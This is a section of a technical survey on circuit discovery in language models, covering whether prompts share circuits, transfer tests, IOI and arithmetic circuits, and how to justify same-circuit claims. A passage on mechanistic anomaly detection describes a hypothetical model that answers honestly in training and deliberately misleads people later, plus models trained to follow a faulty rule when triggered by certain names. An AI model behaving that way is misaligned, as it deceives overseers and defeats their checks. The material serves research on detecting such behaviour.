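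This success is hard to reconcile with the idea that every prompt has its own mechanism. For the IOI task, the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset, and their circuits sometimes reproduced the model's answer when the original prompt's circuit failed. In one example, seven circuits of about 500 edges each, six from single prompts and one from averaged scores, shared 66 edges. The overlap index between circuits was typically about 0.3, compared with less than 0.01 for random circuits of this size. Wu and Barez think that the circuits are variants of a common mechanism, and that scores from one prompt are too imprecise to select the right edges reliably.

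### Whether the difference survives a transfer test

Makou and colleagues treat a difference in edges as evidence of different mechanisms only if each circuit also loses more performance on the other's prompts than noise would explain. The two views disagree about whether circuits with different structures show such a loss when tested on each other's prompts.

Most of the evidence for distinct mechanisms doesn't include a test of how well one circuit performs on the prompts used to find another. Wu and colleagues rely on the overlap and rankings of edges, except in the case with plural verbs. Franco and colleagues base their argument on signals. Wu and Barez do run circuits on held-out prompts, but they keep only the best circuit and don't compare its score with a noise baseline.

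Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests with a noise baseline. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The IOI variants included prompts with three people, passive sentences, and labels such as "Person X" instead of names. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested the circuit found on one variant on the other and measured how far it fell short of the circuit found on that second variant.

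To estimate the noise, they resampled a variant's 200 test prompts twice, measured the same circuit's faithfulness on both samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The variant's baseline was the 95th percentile of the differences between the two faithfulness scores. The median baseline was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' baselines.

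Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Rai and colleagues treat the seven as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms, because a circuit that transfers in only one direction may contain the other. One of the seven is the switch from names to letters in GPT-2 small. The names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. These shortfalls of 27 and 13 points were well above the baseline of 4 points, and exact patching also gave large shortfalls in both directions.

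Edge overlap poorly predicted whether circuits transferred, as Makou and colleagues would expect. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of only 0.58.

However, the noise baseline covers only the choice of test prompts, not variation in discovery, which can give one prompt variant a much better circuit than another. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on IOI prompts that mention the giver first scored 0.89 on prompts with an extra remark in the middle, while the circuit found on the prompts with the extra remark scored only 0.56 on them.

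Two results weaken the evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for names and letters. The circuit found on prompts that mention the giver first scored 0.85 on names in either order, better than the names' own circuit, and 0.77 on letters, 0.06 below the letters' own circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where circuits also failed to transfer between names and letters in either direction, a circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.99 on names and 0.80 on letters, compared with 0.93 and 0.84 for their own circuits. Circuits found only on names can therefore work well on both, so the failures to transfer may come from the particular circuits that Rai and colleagues compared rather than from two mechanisms. The repeated draws in the Pythia experiments do measure this variation between circuits.

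The test can also miss failures, because it treats only low scores as failures. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an entity-binding circuit found on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, nearly twice the full model's score. The test counts this as a successful transfer, although the circuit reproduces the model poorly.

Transfer results were mixed for the order of names, which separated the clusters in GPT-2 small. The circuit from prompts that mention the giver first scored 0.55 on prompts that mention the recipient first, close to the 0.59 of their own circuit. The recipient-first circuit scored 0.52 on giver-first prompts, far below the 0.85 of their own circuit. This doesn't refute Franco and colleagues, because the same heads and edges could carry different signals for each order, and a transfer test on edges would not reveal the difference. Makou and colleagues also kept the prompt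 format fixed, while Franco and colleagues compared different formats, so both could be right about the prompts they studied.

### Grouping prompts before discovery

If a model may use several mechanisms on the same dataset, researchers can divide the prompts into groups and find a circuit for each group. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. For each prompt, their method scores every edge and records the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar sets, and an ordinary discovery method finds one circuit per group.

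In GPT-2 small, the method sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence prompts into seven groups, and no group contained prompts from both tasks. Each group's circuit worked well on some or all of the prompts from its own task and poorly on nearly all of the others. When Rai and colleagues divided the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked about equally well on both tasks.

Within a single task, the method had to be given the number of groups, because it otherwise formed too many. For the seven pairs that didn't transfer in either direction, it put the two variants mostly into different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, while random groups produced a visible boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

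Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism. The groups are based on the same kind of edge scores used to find the circuits, so noise in the scores can put prompts in different groups even if the model handles them the same way.

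## Testing whether a new input runs through the same circuit

Grouping works on prompts that researchers already have, but people keep giving models new ones. Test results might apply to a new prompt if the model handles it with the same mechanism it used in the tests, but might not if a different mechanism produces a similar output.

### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano (2022) made this argument in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In his example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. On every trusted input, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras.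 Since the picture can't distinguish the two cases, Christiano proposes explaining the trusted predictions in terms of the model's weights, then testing whether that explanation also applies to the new prediction.

Suppose $f(x)$ is a number computed from the model's output on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is its average over trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the test measures how much of the deviation $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal explanation accounts for. The test concerns how the model handles the input, so whether the input looks unusual doesn't determine whether it passes.

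A circuit seems a natural candidate for the explanation, but finding the same components at work isn't enough, because they can be at work for different reasons. Christiano also imagines a model that answers honestly in training and deliberately misleads people later, and he hopes to tell the two behaviours apart even though they "involve the same parts of the model". A simpler case is a model that says "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It might do so because it judges the first to be true or because it judges the second to be, and the same attention heads could presumably pass on either judgement. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation at the time, and Christiano called the plan a "vague hope".

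Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple versions of the idea. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted detectors to the models' activations on easy prompts with names from the first set, then tested the detectors on harder prompts with other names from both sets.

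One detector gave a faulty-rule prompt a higher anomaly score than a normal prompt 94% of the time in Mistral 7B and 79% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B (chance is 50%). In Mistral, the figure was still 93% when both methods led to the same answer, so the detector wasn't just detecting wrong answers. But it had access to unlabelled test prompts, which nobody would have when the first anomalous input arrives. Detectors without this access did somewhat worse, and none worked on every model and task. Some of them used the estimated effect of ablating each attention head, which is similar to the scores used to find a circuit.

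Detection usually became harder when Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind instead of one. The earlier detectors probably responded to the name rather than the method. The later ones may still respond partly to the kind of name, because the model has to represent that before it can select a method.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the IOI circuit on prompts that it should be unable to solve if its published explanation is correct. According to that explanation, the circuit finds all the names, discards any that occur more than once and outputs the one that remains. If the prompt also repeats the correct answer, "Mary", no name remains. They repeated her name once by inserting "Mary was happy" before the second half of the prompt, and twice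 by also inserting "Mary sat on a bench". They tested 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of Mary | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, IOI circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model's preference for the right name weakens with each repetition, but the circuit's stays strong. The circuit solves prompts on which it should fail, and it performs better on them than the full model.

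Mean ablation causes the circuit's near-perfect accuracy on prompts that repeat both names. On the original prompts, only the second "John" needs a path to the heads that detect duplicates, so the circuit leaves out the paths from all other words. Nainani and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, which removed the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit could detect only the repeated "John", so it suppressed "John" every time. In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed this difference and concluded that the circuit transfers almost perfectly.

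Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit for each new kind of prompt. Both new circuits kept all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, and each repetition of "Mary" added 10 edges. The Jaccard index between the new and original edges is 0.92 for one repetition and 0.85 for two. The search was somewhat biased toward this result because it started from the original circuit and added paths to it. Still, when the researchers patched every head in the model, the original heads again had the largest effects.

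With two repetitions, the added edges brought the circuit's logit difference much closer to the model's, from 1.95 above it to 0.25 below. With one repetition, they brought it only slightly closer, from 0.60 above to 0.50 below.

Whether the new prompts run through the same circuit depends on what one compares. The heads are identical, the edges differ slightly, and the transfer test shows that the old circuit misrepresents the model. The new edges lead to heads that were already in the circuit and differ from the old ones only in the word they start from, so a researcher who counts an edge once for all token positions, as ACDC does, would probably find no difference in the edges.

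### Failures on ordinary prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts of the kind used to find it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits on 1,000 clean prompts each, pairing every clean prompt with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. They used resample ablation and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

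| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit did worst on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly favoured "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The other four involve a basketball, so romance can't fully explain the failures. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so components that track gender may also contribute.

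The Greater-Than circuit failed less severely. In the ten worst cases, the circuit's top prediction still matched the model's. These cases paired a clean prompt that allows few answers, such as the years after 94, with a corrupted prompt that allows almost any.

Much of the divergence comes from how clean and corrupted prompts are paired. In the original IOI tests, the corrupted prompt kept the place and object of the clean one. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso restored this rule, the mean divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59. The worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a divergence of roughly 8.8. The mean can therefore be low even when the circuit fails severely on some prompts that look like all the others.

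### Arithmetic in words

If test results carry over between inputs that share a circuit, a shared circuit should predict whether a model succeeds on new inputs. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in words in three languages. Each model's numeric circuit was the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores on the problems in digits.

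To score the neurons, they swapped plus and minus in each problem and measured which neurons made the model prefer its answer to the original problem over its answer to the swapped one. They used the model's own answers, so the scores reflected the computation it ran even when its answer was wrong.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | 1 |
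| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

These overlaps are low, but two random sets of this size would have an index of only 0.005. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish, although the trend in Italian was not significant.

Sun's stability scores concern whole groups of problems, whereas de Varda and colleagues also made predictions for single problems. For each one, they measured how strongly the model engaged the numeric circuit by adding up the scores of the circuit's neurons. The model almost always answered wrongly when engagement was low. It was right more often when engagement was high, but still often failed. The correlation between engagement and success was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English (median 0.38), 11 in Spanish (median 0.32) and 9 in Italian (median 0.29). Patching the neurons' activations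 directly gave similar results, while patching random neurons gave much weaker ones.

If a model doesn't engage the numeric circuit, that is therefore a warning sign that its answer is wrong, but a model that does engage it may still get the answer wrong. This asymmetry arises partly because the median model gets 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so almost any sign would seem to predict failure on them.

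In Llama-3.1-8B, a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, predicted success at least as well as engagement did. Uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in success in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for engagement. Engagement still added some information beyond uncertainty. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure whether two formats engage the same neurons but can't tell what those neurons compute.

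### Components that every task shares

Prompts can appear to share a circuit because the model uses some components for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks and five models. It counted a head or MLP block as shared if it appeared in at least half of the circuits for a task's prompts, and these shared components made up 88.6% of each circuit on average. That figure fell to 60.8% when components had to appear in at least 85% of the circuits, and to 38.5% when they had to appear in all of them.

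A bare majority and unanimity are both poor standards. A component that appears in just over half of the 1,000 circuits is missing from nearly as many. Requiring it to appear in all 1,000 can exclude, by chance, components that almost always matter. A component with a 99.9% chance of entering each circuit, independently of the others, has only a 37% chance of entering every one.

High reuse within a task is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism if unrelated tasks reuse the same components. EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while its circuits overlapped by only 0.23 with those that RelP, another gradient-based method, found for the same task. A rule that counted any overlap above 0.5 as the same circuit would often match the circuits for an addition problem and a science question, but would usually fail to match the circuits that two methods found for one task.

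The Gemma 2 models are an extreme case, with circuits that consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks and included most of the blocks in the model. The circuit for the IOI task was identical to the circuit for evaluating logical expressions such as "true and false". But Gemma 2 2B got every IOI prompt right and at most 64% of the logical expressions, where guessing would give 50%, so the matching circuits did not mean that the model performed similarly on both tasks.

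The ablation tests supported the same conclusion. The table shows how much more accuracy a task lost, in percentage points, when the researchers ablated its own circuit instead of another task's, averaged over tasks and models.

| Nodes and discovery method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
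| Single neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Mean ablation led to the same conclusion as zero ablation, and the accuracy losses under the two had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks. However, the researchers used mean ablation only to retest circuits they had already found, so the rerun can't show whether discovery with mean ablation would have selected the same components.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token on every task. These shared components may be necessary for every answer without helping to explain how the model reaches any particular answer.

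Neurons were more specific to a task but recurred far less from prompt to prompt. The researchers also tested Gemma 2 2B with learned features, which a separate network extracts from the activations. The model still got every answer right when they ablated the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts, but ablating each prompt's own most important features made the right name more than 100,000 times less probable.

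They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Each prompt's own set was several times larger than the shared set, which may account for part of the difference. If so, two prompts can share features because of their common template even when the model selects the name differently in each.

### What a same-circuit claim has to state

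Researchers who claim that a new input runs through the same circuit should first state the discovery settings and keep them the same for old and new inputs. These settings include how to construct the corrupted prompts, since pairing the prompts differently was enough to change the IOI circuit's mean divergence from 0.59 to 5.15. For mean ablation, they also include which prompts are used to compute the averages.

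The same numerical threshold can mean different things on different inputs. An edge that adds 0.3 to the logit difference accounts for about 9% of the full model's logit difference on ordinary IOI prompts, but 24% when "Mary" occurs three times. A researcher should therefore say whether the threshold is an absolute amount, a share of the model's score or a number of edges.

The new input also needs a baseline from old inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Suppose a researcher measures the KL divergence between the circuit and the model on 59 such prompts, chosen at random. The largest of these values has a 95% probability of being at or above the 95th percentile for prompts of that kind, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. A new prompt with a higher divergence than all 59 is therefore unusual compared with the old prompts.

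Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a general formula for the number of prompts required. It assumes that all the prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't bound how badly the circuit may fail on a new kind of prompt. Repeating discovery on bootstrap samples would also show how much the circuit varies from sample to sample.

Measuring the overlap with an unrelated task's circuit provides a second point of comparison. If the circuits for old and new IOI prompts have an overlap of 0.60, and the circuits for IOI and addition have an overlap of 0.56, most of the 0.60 probably comes from components that the model uses for both tasks. Both overlaps should be measured with the same model, circuit size and node type, because each of these affects the result.

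The old circuit then has to pass an edge-level transfer test on the new input, since the more lenient source-level test can hide differences between edges. The test should count overshooting the model's score as a failure. Otherwise the IOI circuit would pass on prompts with three mentions of "Mary", where its logit difference is more than twice the model's.

Finally, a claim that a new input runs through the same circuit should be backed by results for single inputs as well as averages. When Nainani and colleagues repeated "Mary" once in their prompts, both the model and the new circuit did better if "Mary" came before "John". The overall average lay between the results for the two orders, so it was accurate for neither. Someone studying one particular input also can't rely on an average over similar inputs.

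### A hypothetical with 18 runs

Suppose a model supplies the right name in 500 short stories, and a researcher wants to know whether an email ending in "John sent a copy to" runs through the same circuit. The researcher uses three ablations (zero, mean and resample), two metrics (logit difference and KL divergence) and three thresholds (100, 300 and 1,000 edges), which gives 18 combinations. Mean ablation uses activations averaged over corrupted prompts in the same format as the prompt being tested.

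For each combination, the researcher finds a circuit on the stories, runs it on the email and measures how far it departs from the full model (its error). A run supports the claim if this error is no larger than the 95th percentile of the circuit's errors on held-out stories, and smaller than the error of an equally large circuit for an unrelated task.

If all 18 runs agree, the result doesn't depend on which of these options is used. But their agreement is much weaker evidence than 18 independent confirmations, because every run uses the same model and email. The runs also share only six rankings of edges, since the three thresholds just keep different numbers of edges from each ranking.

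Requiring all 18 runs to agree also changes the error rate. By design, each run rejects about 5% of ordinary stories. If the runs were independent, an ordinary story would pass all of them about 40% of the time ($0.95^{18}$). If they always gave the same result, it would pass about 95% of the time. The researcher can measure the actual rate by putting the held-back stories through all 18 runs.

If only some runs agree, which ones agree matters more than how many. The table shows two possible results, each with 12 agreements. Each cell gives the number of thresholds at which the run agrees.

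| Ablation | Result 1, logit difference | Result 1, KL divergence | Result 2, logit difference | Result 2, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Mean | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Resample | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In Result 1, every run with zero ablation fails. This could happen if a component outside the circuit adds nothing to the logit difference on stories but adds 2 on every email, clean or corrupted. Only zero ablation removes this constant contribution, so the story circuit fails only in those runs. The researcher could still claim that the model chooses between the names the same way in emails as in stories, but not that the story circuit produces the whole answer. Zero ablation might also disrupt the model more on emails than on stories, which the researcher could check by replacing activations with their averages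 over general web text instead of with zeros.

Suppose all six failures in Result 2 occur with circuits of 100 edges. Then the smallest circuits probably leave out edges that matter a little more for emails, which the larger circuits include. The claim would hold only for circuits of 300 edges or more. If the failures were scattered across the thresholds, noise near the limit would be a more likely explanation, and testing more emails would help.

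If no run agrees, the story circuit doesn't explain the model's output on the email. But the model may still use the same heads. The IOI circuit didn't match the model's behavior when "Mary" occurred three times, yet the circuit for those prompts contained all of the IOI circuit's heads. The researcher should also check that the model can do the task in emails and that the corrupted email removes the intended information.

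### A component that matters only on the new input

Even when all 18 runs agree, the email may use a component that no story used. If a component is inactive on every story and its corrupted version, removing it changes neither metric under any ablation, so all 18 searches leave it out. Adding more ablations, metrics or thresholds wouldn't help, because the stories contain no evidence about that component.

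The transfer test does use the email and will often reveal such a component, as in Result 1, but it can miss one that is, for instance, part of a node already in the circuit. The first MLP block may be in all 18 circuits and contain a neuron that responds only to email addresses. If that neuron supplies the name directly, the circuit contains it and so reproduces the model's output perfectly, even though the model finds the name in a new way.

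The effects of two new components may also cancel out, which the adversarial test described earlier could reveal. A component could also affect only the words after the name, which neither metric measures.

Smaller nodes would help with the neuron in the MLP block, but they make the comparison harder. Most neurons in a prompt's circuit are missing from most other circuits for the same task, so a neuron found only in the email's circuit wouldn't be unusual. Running discovery on the email itself has the same problem, and scores from a single prompt are noisy.

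### Fixing one setting in advance

A researcher could avoid the 18 runs by choosing one ablation, one metric and one threshold before looking at any results. This prevents anyone from picking the combination that gives the desired answer, and it keeps the false rejection rate near 5%. It also makes sense for a narrow question, such as how the model chooses between two names. A researcher asking only that has good reason to use resample ablation and logit difference, and a failure under zero ablation may be irrelevant.

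This is enough for a claim about those settings, but may not be enough to extend test results to new inputs. If the researcher had chosen resample ablation in advance, all the runs would have agreed in Result 1, and the researcher would have missed the component that responds to emails. Suppose tests on the stories had shown that the model never gives a confidential document to the wrong person. That result might not hold for emails, because the model's behaviour on emails also depends on a component that those tests didn't cover.

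The experiments by Nainani and colleagues show the same risk with a real circuit. Choosing accuracy as the metric in advance would have been honest and consistent, but the IOI circuit would still have passed on prompts where it misrepresented the model. Fixing a setting in advance prevents selective reporting, but the setting can still miss ways the circuit differs from the model.

The researcher can keep the advantages of a fixed choice by naming one combination as the main test and saying in advance what failure under each of the others would mean. In the email example, the researcher could state in the plan that failure under zero ablation limits the claim to the choice between names, and so couldn't later dismiss such a failure as irrelevant.
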